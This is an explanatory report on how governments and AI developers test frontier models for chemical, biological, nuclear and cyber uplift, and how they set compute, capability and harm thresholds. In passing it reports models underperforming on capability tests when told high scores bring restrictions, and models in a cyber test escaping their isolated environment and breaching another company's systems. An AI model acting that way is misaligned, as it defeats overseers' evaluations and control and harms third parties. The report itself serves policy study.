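# Government measurement of dangerous AI capabilities: tests and thresholds for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risk

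## What governments want to measure, and why

Several governments test advanced AI models to find out whether a model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, or mount a damaging cyberattack. They concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Public bodies that run these tests include Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's testing centre, now called CAISI. The companies that build the models also run their own tests.

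Governments want to know whether a new AI model makes it easier to build a mass-casualty weapon or carry out a crippling cyberattack. They can't test this directly, because that would mean asking people to build the weapon, and waiting for an attack would give them the answer too late. So officials rely on indirect evidence, such as exam questions put to the model, trials in which volunteers do safe laboratory work with its help, practice attacks on simulated networks, and expert estimates. Most disputes in this field are about how well such evidence shows whether a model would make a real attack easier.

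Until recently, governments mostly left the testing to the companies. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) describes technical expertise in advanced AI as concentrated in a handful of firms, with the government "playing catch-up". *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how states could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that without some view into the companies, officials might not know that a catastrophically dangerous model existed before its release. The companies' own tests also no longer give clear results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says several developers released models in 2025 with extra protections because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. The same report describes an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities grow quickly but evidence about risk arrives slowly, so governments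 may entrench useless rules if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait for proof.

### The basic terms

One household example will serve for all of the terms: a model that helps people repair washing machines.

A *capability* is what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it, whether or not the released product allows it. Suppose a tester describes a machine's leak in one vague line and the model gives the wrong cause. The tester then supplies the service manual and a photograph and allows ten attempts, and the model correctly identifies a worn seal. This shows that the model has the capability to diagnose the leak. The tester's extra work is called *elicitation*, and it matters to governments because a real attacker may work just as hard. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which later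 became CAISI, tells evaluators to push performance as high as they can by adjusting prompts, building software around the model or training it further. It also tells them to account for any greater resources attackers could have when they interpret the results.

*Safeguards* are the refusal training, filters and account checks that limit what users can get. A manufacturer might have its chatbot decline every repair question and recommend a technician. The model may still be able to answer, and a user who finds the right wording can get around the refusal. The U.S. AI Safety Institute calls safeguards "often brittle" for roughly this reason. Anyone can download and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, and can therefore train the refusals away. Testers therefore need a version without safeguards to measure a model's capability, and the finished product to measure what the public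 can get out of it.

*Uplift* is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Those other tools are the *baseline*. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose expressing uplift as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of people with the model and H is the performance of people without it. If 40 of 100 owners repair their machines using repair videos and a search engine, and 60 of another 100 do so when they also have the model, U is 1.5. If the comparison group had no videos or search engine, perhaps only 10 would succeed, and U would be 6 even though the model is the same. An uplift figure therefore means little without knowing what tools the comparison group had.

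The ratio also doesn't show how high the success rates are. It equals 5 whether success rises from 10 in 100 to 50 in 100 or from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000. When nobody succeeds without the model, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a sign of a wholly new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. This seems right for a task that people cannot do unaided. In a small study, though, a comparison group can score zero by chance, so studies should report the raw counts alongside the ratio.

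A *threshold* is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which some action should be taken. The manufacturer might announce before any testing that it will close its telephone helpline once 80 out of 100 owners can manage with the model. Setting the number first makes it harder to change once the result is in and acting on it would be expensive. AI companies have written thresholds into their safety policies, and the usual action is to tighten security or restrict the release.

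### From a test score to harm

For a high score to lead to a catastrophe, the model has to perform a task, a person has to succeed at that task with the model's help, that person has to complete the whole project that the task is part of, and harm has to follow. A government that sees only the score has to judge how likely each step is, given the one before.

A score may misstate what the model can do. If test questions leaked into the training data, the model may recall answers that it could not have worked out, which makes the score too high. Scores that are too low are more worrying for a safety test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and that in some experiments models scored lower on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions. Weak elicitation, where testers fail to draw out the model's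 full ability, also lowers the score, and from outside it can be hard to tell which of the two has happened.

The risk also depends on the person using the model. Someone with no training may not know what to ask, or may be unable to tell a good answer from a confident wrong one. Ordinary tests don't measure this. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks scored the same way for every model, involves no user. Red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous help, usually stops once the harmful content appears, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, so it doesn't show whether anybody could act on it. They recommend comparing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. If the model does as well alone as people do with it, the people were only passing its answers along.

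They also face a problem that no arrangement of groups can solve. For ethical and safety reasons, researchers must use a *proxy*, an acceptable task that stands in for the dangerous one, and success at the proxy may not predict success at the dangerous task. Their remedy is to show first that a proxy predicts performance on other, similar tasks. That would help, but researchers would still have to argue that the dangerous task is similar enough to the safe ones for the prediction to hold.

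Being able to complete one task is also far from being able to complete a project. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that harm to the public often requires a chain of tasks, and that a model helps with only some of them. How much that help matters depends on which tasks they are. If a project has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the chance of finishing is about 11%, and a model that makes one step certain raises it only to about 13%. If nine steps have an 80% chance and one has a 1% chance, the chance of finishing is about 0.13%, and a model that raises the hard step to 80% increases it eighty-fold, to about 11%. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes tests based on this reasoning, which it calls bottleneck assessments. Experts identify the step that they believe holds attackers back,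 and testers check whether the model can remove that obstacle. If the experts choose the wrong step, even a careful test will give a misleading result.

A model's failure on a single step can be more informative than its success. The U.S. AI Safety Institute observes that weak performance on a subtask can strongly indicate that a model will do badly at the full task. It suggests starting with cheap tests that might rule out a dangerous capability, and moving to more expensive and precise tests if the cheap ones don't rule it out. This approach worked well while models failed the cheap tests, but once a model passes them, evaluators have to rely on slow and expensive ones. A failed subtask is also reassuring only if an attacker would need the model's help with it, and a trained attacker may not.

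There is some direct evidence that AI's help with writing a plan may not carry over to the physical work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compares two biology studies. In one, the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with a frontier model as for non-experts with only the internet. In the other, 153 people worked in a laboratory, and the researchers found no significant effect of AI on whether they completed a multistage procedure. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to what models from late 2026 would do.

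Even a finished project may not lead to harm. The person may have no way to deliver the weapon, the police may intervene, or the target may have fixed the flaw in its software.

In cyber work, models can also carry out more of the steps themselves. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models undergoing an internal cyber test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. People had set the test, but the models carried out much of the intrusion on their own. A trial that compares people with and without the model would miss this kind of risk, because it measures how much the model helps people rather than what it can do without them.

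### The same model in different hands

The CSIS paper uses a gate and a ladder to describe who gains from a model. The *gate* is the point beyond which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. The *ladder* is everything the actor can use to reach it, including expertise, money, materials, premises and staff. Every actor starts with some rungs, and AI adds some of the missing ones. The gate's height represents how hard the outcome is to reach, not how many people it would hurt.

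In the case of nuclear weapons, a model may explain uranium enrichment to a novice, but it does not supply centrifuges or fissile material, so the novice is still far from being able to build a weapon. A trained scientist starts with more knowledge and may need the model only for a specialism outside their own, but still lacks the material and the facilities. A state with scientific staff and a civilian nuclear industry already has most of what it needs to build a weapon. The paper cites an argument by David Allison and Stephen Herzog that AI could lower the remaining barriers of technical and tacit knowledge for such a state.

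In biology, a trained scientist is more worrying than a novice, because someone with laboratory access and practical skill may need a model's help with only a few steps. Cyberattacks take place almost entirely on computers, where a model can act directly, so it may be able to carry out most of the steps even for an unskilled attacker.

How much uplift a model gives depends on who is using it. A trial with undergraduates measures uplift for people like undergraduates. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that evaluators of chemical and biological risk separate states from non-state actors, and divide non-state actors into organised violent groups with some funding, individuals with doctoral-level expertise, and lone actors or small groups with little funding or expertise. It puts particular weight on lowered barriers for less sophisticated actors. Far more people lack advanced training than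 have it, so a small rise in each novice's chances could add up, provided that the rise is enough for any of them to succeed.

The CSIS paper lists what an evaluation should report. The evaluator should name the outcome and the actor, including what the actor already has, then identify the bottleneck that the model weakens and the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. The evaluator should also record which human and physical obstacles remain, and whether the same capability helps defenders. Most published scores contain much less than this. However, this approach has no unit for comparing how far different models move an actor toward the outcome, or for measuring how far the actor still has to go. A government that wants to set a threshold needs something like this.

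### Capability and risk

The U.S. AI Safety Institute defines risk as a combination of the probability that a harm occurs and its magnitude. It says misuse risk depends on the model and also on whether anyone wants to do the harm, whether they can get the materials, whether safeguards stop them, and how well society can defend itself. These other factors can change while the model's capability stays the same. For example, the risk rises if a thief copies the model's parameters from the developer's servers, and it falls if suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their customers. Defenders can also use the capability. Hugging Face reported that AI helped it reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events from the July intrusion in hours rather than days.

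Most testing measures capability, because testers can run a model but cannot test a terrorist's intentions. Governments hold most of the knowledge about the other factors, such as intent. Under the guideline, developers assess what the model can do, while government agencies contribute what they know about threat actors and past incidents, some of it secret. This is a stronger reason for government involvement than distrust of the companies, because even an honest developer would not know who is trying to build a weapon or what they are missing.

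### How governments took up the work

The proposal that governments should measure AI predates the current fear of weapons. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, argued that governments were falling behind the technology partly because they lacked timely information about it. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating the measurement to track changes over time. They wanted governments to own the core of the monitoring system, even if universities or firms did part of the work. Otherwise, they predicted, the gap in knowledge between states and companies would widen and produce "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking".

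Whittlestone and Clark's broad list of things to measure included bias in facial recognition, the competitiveness of national research and progress in robotics. Security was one item among many, though the paper suggested that a spike in research on AI for cyberattack might prompt a government to spend more on defence. They expected governments to test what an ordinary customer could buy, and said they were not asking for privileged access to companies' internal technology. Governments need that kind of access to test a frontier model before release or without its safeguards.

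Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The American institute's early team had neither the funding nor the access to work inside the leading companies, according to a retrospective in Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. The institute's draft guideline of January 2025 still covered sexual abuse imagery alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

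The emphasis then moved towards national security. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would answer to the White House's science policy director and the National Cyber Director.

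The tests also narrowed to hacking. In August 2026 the Trump administration settled the details of voluntary tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The White House official who confirmed the tests did not immediately say what metrics the government would use or how it would report the results.

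## What a threshold can be set on: computing power, capability or harm

Lawmakers and AI companies have tried setting thresholds on three quantities: the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, and the harm that could follow from its use. Computing power is the easiest to measure but has the weakest connection to weapons. Harm is what governments care about, but no test measures it. Capability falls somewhere between the two, and the companies base most of their own thresholds on it.

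### Computing power

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a common type of language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 10²⁶ operations. The developer chooses both numbers, so it knows the total before training starts.

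The executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023 used 10²⁶ operations as its main threshold. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a company whose model would exceed it had to notify the government before developing the model, report who held the model's parameters and how they were protected, and share the results of red-teaming. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) points out that the order also set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A month later, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reported that no known model had passed 10²⁶, so the order seems to have been revoked before any finished model reached its main threshold.

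The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵. Above that level, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can try to persuade the Commission that its model doesn't pose such a risk.

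California's SB 53, signed in 2025, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Developers who train models above that threshold must publish basic information about new models and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what would count as a violation is legally unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

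These laws use compute to decide which companies have to test, report or publish. None of them forbids training a model above the threshold. Companies can treat the compute thresholds as a purely legal matter. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, depends on them, but its own safety policy does not.

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that American policymakers settled on compute because nobody had specified the harm to be prevented. They say research had shown that language models improve quite predictably with more compute. Compute also suited existing export controls, because officials can count chips and license their shipment. Officials kept warning about CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, but never defined what would count as turning AI into a weapon. The 2023 order cited these dangers but set its threshold as a number of operations. Gupta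 and Reddie say compute "steadily became the objective" because there was no definition of the harm to check that number against.

Gupta and Reddie's main evidence is how easily the rules changed. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework that restricted exports of advanced chips and trained models, using compute to determine which models it covered. Within four months, under a new president, the department announced that it would rescind the framework, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomatic relations. In December 2025 the administration allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie observe that these decisions turned into negotiations over commercial interests. No one had specified what evidence would show that the risk of weapons had fallen, so officials did not have to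 provide any.

Critics also argue that a compute threshold misses dangerous systems. Ukraine's military uses models with only millions of parameters, running on modest hardware. Chinese companies have trained leading models on chips that complied with American export controls.

These examples do less damage to the laws described above than they first appear to. The Chinese models show that limits on chips failed to hold back capability, but not whether a training threshold would catch the resulting models. No rule about help with CBRN weapons would cover Ukraine's battlefield systems. Gupta and Reddie also mention more relevant research, which showed that people could readily repurpose AI built for drug discovery to propose thousands of potentially lethal compounds. Specialised models like this can need far less compute than a frontier language model. The 2023 order partly addressed this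 problem by setting a lower threshold for biological models, but that threshold would not have covered a model trained on chemical structures.

Khlaaf and colleagues dispute the link between compute and capability. They point to demonstrations that developers can build equally capable copies of large models with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Training compute also leaves out the computing used to run the model, which can greatly affect performance. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, cite cyber tests in which performance rose by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, when testers let the same model process 100 million tokens instead of 10 million.

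The best argument for a compute threshold is that compute is known before anyone can run a test. A rule that requires testing for every dangerous model is circular, since testing is how a government would find out which models are dangerous. By the time there is a test result, the model exists and somebody could steal it. A compute threshold lets officials choose which models to examine and ask for information while the developer is still planning. A model that deliberately does badly on a test also cannot change the number of operations used to train it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute on these grounds as a first filter that should lead to closer scrutiny but should not decide by itself what precautions a company must take.

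Gupta and Reddie would also keep compute thresholds. They want government testers to keep measuring what different combinations of data, algorithms and hardware can do, and officials to revise the thresholds when the results change. On this view, the thresholds are "downstream instruments". The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, and a threshold's usefulness depends largely on whether anyone updates it. If the compute needed for a particular ability halves every year, an ability that first took 10²⁶ operations will take 10²⁵ after a little over three years. A model trained with that much compute could have the ability and still fall below a threshold left at 10²⁶. The EU law allows the Commission to amend its figure.

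### Capability

A capability threshold describes something a model can do or help a person do. The US government uses one for cyber ability in Executive Order 14409, but the level is classified, so most of the public wording comes from companies. Anterola and colleagues compare the wording used by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but two of the three policies have changed since the versions they quote. The most recent published texts are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July; Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April; and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI was rewriting its framework as of August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

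For chemical and biological weapons, the thresholds are as follows.

| Threshold | Who receives the help | Baseline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | None stated | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 | An event comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
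| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can do all the work itself | None stated | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or producing a regulated or new biological one |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | No generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
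| Google, tracked level | "Low to medium resourced actors" | No generative AI | Attacks causing "significant but not severe harm" |

Anterola and colleagues find that the three companies roughly agree at the lower level, where each describes help for people without advanced skills or resources. They add that this agreement is only in the wording. Even the wording differs in ways that could change whether a model crosses the threshold. Google describes actors by their resources, while the other two describe them by their training, so a trained biologist with no money is a "low resourced" actor but not a novice. OpenAI's threshold covers creating a threat, while Anthropic's also requires deploying it, so a model that helped with production but not delivery could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

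The thresholds also cover different weapons. Google's covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Anthropic's two cover only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological help as a research area, without a threshold, and says it would consult the US government because the subject involves classified information. It also prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as an indicator for the whole chemical and biological category, so it might miss a model with unusual ability in chemistry.

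The choice of baseline affects whether a threshold captures gradual increases in risk. Suppose each new generation of models makes a novice 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the one before. Each model would look like a small change from its predecessor, but after five generations the novice would be about 2.5 times as likely to succeed as at the start. OpenAI's fixed baseline of 2021 and Google's baseline without generative AI would both capture that growth. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons includes the best models of 2023, so it leaves out whatever help those models already gave.

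A fixed baseline becomes harder to reproduce every year. Researchers cannot easily give volunteers in a trial today the internet of 2021, because search engines now include AI-written answers and much of what people publish online comes from AI. Researchers can block the obvious AI tools, but the comparison group will still have some help that didn't exist in 2021.

A company may also consider competitors' models when deciding whether to release its own. Google says that if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, the extra risk from its release is probably low. Anterola and colleagues describe a similar allowance for "marginal risk" in OpenAI's framework. This reasoning makes sense for a single release, since withholding one model does little good if an equivalent is freely available. But if every company reasons this way, protections on all their models could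 weaken to match those of the least careful company.

The policies have less in common on cyberattacks. OpenAI's High threshold applies when a model removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by carrying out whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities automatically. Its Critical threshold includes finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named the first model the company had placed at that level. Neither OpenAI threshold specifies an attacker or a baseline, which makes some sense if the model itself may be the attacker. Google's threshold depends on whether the model gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Because this requires a judgement about consequences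 as well as ability, a model could reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google's.

Anthropic has no cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy listed cyber operations as a possible danger but said the exact threshold was not yet clear, and the February 2026 rewrite dropped the category. Anterola and colleagues illustrate the effect with two models from April 2026. On a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. Only GPT-5.5, the weaker model on this test, came under a cyber threshold, which brought extra safeguards.

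They propose a common minimum to close this gap. Any model that can complete the full simulated attack at all would trigger stronger safeguards, provided that testers fix the token budget, the software around the model and the number of attempts in advance. They chose "at all" because it is easier to defend than a particular percentage, and because no model before 2026 had completed the attack even once. To avoid relying on one lucky attempt, they would require the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to be above zero. However, the lower end of the interval they specify, called Clopper–Pearson, is above zero after even one success, so the rule gives no protection against a single fluke. With 1 success in 10 attempts, the interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%. The test could also miss a capable model, since one with no successes in 10 attempts could still have a true success rate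 of up to about 31%. More attempts would help with both problems but would cost more.

Most company thresholds are even less specific. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI published an assessment of 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a number or precise description that would make them measurable. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, so companies could raise their scores with practices that already exist.

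The scores need some caution because the assessors marked what companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies do, and acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement. They also took their standard from an earlier paper that shares an author with the assessment. A company that rejected that approach would score badly even if it managed risk well another way. Still, readers can easily check the finding about vague words against the thresholds in the table, none of which includes a test score or a probability.

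Anthropic defends the absence of numbers by arguing in its current policy that AI is changing too fast to specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead, but admits that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. There is a case for flexibility, because a fixed score on a particular test can become meaningless within months, once models can answer every question. But a company that chooses its test only after the model is finished has room to choose one that suits it. Google partly avoids this by setting "alert thresholds" that should give warning before a model reaches a critical level. However, its framework lets the company update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the company judges that the model is still far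 from the critical level.

A threshold worded without a measurement can also cover more models than the company intended. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons applied to a model that could "significantly help" well-supported teams cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In April the company conceded, in a document that Anterola and colleagues quote, that "many models already" gave significant help if one took the language "at face value", but said that this reading did not match the risk it had in mind. In May Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold to track that risk better. The current text lowers the required harm to the level of COVID-19 but requires the model to give more help. The model must be able to substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people. The new version is clearer about what a tester should look for,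 but the revision also shows how much a threshold's meaning can depend on how the company later interprets it.

### Harm

A harm threshold can specify a number of deaths, an amount of damage or the probability of either. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic declines to adopt any statutory definition in its safety policy, which uses "catastrophic risk" to refer generally to harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A separate document deals with SB 53.

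An attack that killed 200 people would therefore count as a catastrophe under California's law but fall well short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Anterola and colleagues point out that a biological threshold aimed at mass casualties would not capture much smaller attacks that the law still covers. A company could meet its own standard in good faith and leave much of the legal risk unexamined.

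Harm is an appealing measure because it puts different dangers on one scale. A government could compare a model that helps many criminals a little with one that helps a single group a great deal. It could also account for how a company releases a model, since giving access to the whole world rather than ten vetted researchers changes the expected harm without changing the model's capabilities.

Anterola and colleagues calculate expected annual harm as E[H] = N × P × h, where N is the number of attempted attacks each year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year with a 2% success rate, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new model doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $300 million, so the model adds $200 million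 a year.

A capability test can help estimate only P. The simulated network attack gives some evidence about P, although a practice network may be easier or harder to attack than a real one. N and h depend mostly on the attackers and their targets, so no test of a model can directly show whether it has crossed a harm threshold.

When Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to cyberattacks, they estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion in harm each year. This figure is proportional to their estimate of the global cost of cybercrime, which they put at $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Many of the other inputs are their own assumptions. About 73% of the total comes from ordinary crime such as phishing and common malware, and the calculation leaves out the ways AI helps defenders. They compare the result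 with SB 53's $1 billion, but acknowledge that the law's figure applies to a single incident, while theirs is the sum of a year of mostly small ones. The total may well be far above $1 billion, as they argue, even if no single attack comes close to meeting the legal definition. At present the estimate is more useful for identifying which facts matter, such as how well a company checks its customers' identities, than for deciding whether to release a model.

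A threshold is even harder to set for biological attacks than for cybercrime, which leaves a record of breaches, losses and known vulnerabilities that researchers can use to correct a bad estimate. Very few deliberate biological attacks have occurred, and effectively no sophisticated ones have succeeded in modern times, so researchers have no observed values for any of the three terms. Anterola and colleagues decline to propose a working threshold and describe only what one might look like. A model would cross it if expert estimates, combined in a simulation that allows for their uncertainty, showed that the model had multiplied the chance of a successful attack by a preset factor, perhaps two. The improvement would have to come at the stages that now hold attackers back, which mostly involve physical work and practical skill. Better answers to factual questions would not count, because the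 leading models already do very well on those. Nobody has yet published the estimates that this threshold would need.

Thresholds stated as probabilities are hard to verify. A government might decide that the annual chance of an AI-assisted attack killing more than 1,000 people should stay below 1 in 10,000. To confirm that from experience alone, with the usual 95% confidence, it would need about 30,000 years without such an attack, under unchanging conditions. Engineers in other industries estimate the risk of rare accidents by testing components and combining their failure rates. That method is less reliable for attacks because an attacker chooses the weakest point and adapts when defenders fix it.

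*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* assigns a different use to each of the three quantities. Compute identifies the models that deserve a closer look. A harm threshold can help decide where to set the capability threshold, which testers can then check the model against. This seems the most sensible arrangement, and it means that nobody has to measure harm each time a company releases a model. But somebody still has to translate the acceptable level of harm into a level of capability, and for biological weapons they have to rely almost entirely on expert judgement. Two careful panels could start from the same limit of 50 deaths and set quite different capability thresholds, and unless an attack took place, there might never be data to show which threshold was more accurate.

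## Which public bodies test models, and with what access

A threshold is of little use to a government that cannot access the model. In the United States and Britain, companies have agreed to give officials access to unreleased models. The European Union's AI Office has the legal power to demand access, but only under certain conditions.

| Body | Must developers cooperate? | Access | After a bad result |
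|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | No | Models before and after release, frequently with safeguards reduced or removed | It can warn the developer and other agencies, but cannot stop a release |
| UK AISI (Britain) | No | Models before release, by agreement, sometimes without safeguards | It can warn the developer, which decides what to change |
| AI Office (European Union) | Yes, if the AI Act covers the model | Documents, the model itself and source code | The Commission can require fixes, restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the developer |

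### The United States

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. When it was renamed in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and securing commercial AI. The White House's AI Action Plan gave it 17 tasks. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, these range from national security evaluations to voluntary standards and the analysis of global competition, so the same small office tests American companies' models, helps those companies and tracks their foreign rivals.

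Two of its six teams deal directly with weapons and hacking. The chemical and biological team tests models on computational tasks, including predicting and designing biological molecules, so it covers specialised scientific models as well as chatbots. The cyber team uses automated tests and tests involving people to measure how well models find software vulnerabilities, write code that exploits them and automate attacks. A third team, Frontier Assessment, works with the companies on pre-release tests and assesses foreign systems.

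Another team, Applied Systems, addresses the problem with proxies described earlier by checking whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to and whether their scores predict anything. It also runs uplift studies, but these measure productivity in ordinary work. None of the six teams specialises in nuclear or radiological weapons, and CAISSI depends on other agencies in those areas.

Developers take part voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. A blog post by stephenvantran (2026), *Washington just became AI's pre-deployment regulator*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to fit the Action Plan. The post's title overstates CAISI's power because, unlike a regulator, CAISI cannot require tests.

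Government evaluators still have substantial access. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the May agreements let them test a model before and after its release, and do some of the work in classified settings. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers "frequently", but apparently not always, supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

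When CAISI lacks expertise, it can turn to the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the AI Safety Institute set up in November 2024 and chaired. The founding members were the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Members develop tests, assess risks and red-team models together. The May agreements let them help evaluate the companies' models, so a nuclear specialist from a national laboratory can examine a model without the laboratory negotiating its own access.

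CAISSI's resources are small for this much work. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In September, none of CAISSI's six teams was hiring.

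The center has also stopped publishing its safety reports on particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Some findings about weapons have to stay secret, but unless the center publishes its method, the number of attempts and a description of the model tested, outsiders cannot tell whether a reassuring result came from a weak model or a weak test. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not released the text of the voluntary testing framework a month after settling it in August. Executive Order 14409 adds a separate classified assessment of cyber ability.

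Control of the center has been moving towards the White House. About six months before the October plan to move three CAISI officials, Lutnick had invited the White House's science policy director and the National Cyber Director to co-manage the center, according to a report relayed by Reuters. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Also in October, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy across the government.

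### Britain

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests whether models can help with chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and studies safeguards and the risk of people losing control of AI systems. When its name changed in 2025, it began to focus more firmly on security and crime. It has no statutory power to demand a model and doesn't certify models as safe.

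The institute does have far more money than CAISSI, about $80 million a year judging by the comparison with CAISSI's budget. In 2025 it said it had more than 100 technical staff. This lets it employ its own specialists in biology and computer security and keep them working on the same problem from one model to the next.

The institute has obtained deep access without legal powers. In September 2025 OpenAI described giving the institute's testers models without safeguards, unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and the internal policies behind them. The testers looked for ways around OpenAI's protections against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, which it used to make repairs. With only the finished product, they would have found it much harder to tell which layer of protection had failed.

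This arrangement works well when the developer wants to find the weakness. If the institute found a dangerous capability that the developer preferred to play down, it could warn the company, ministers and perhaps the public, but it could not order a delay. The institute might also lose access to the next model if it published a damaging result, so its leaders have a reason to be tactful.

### The European Union

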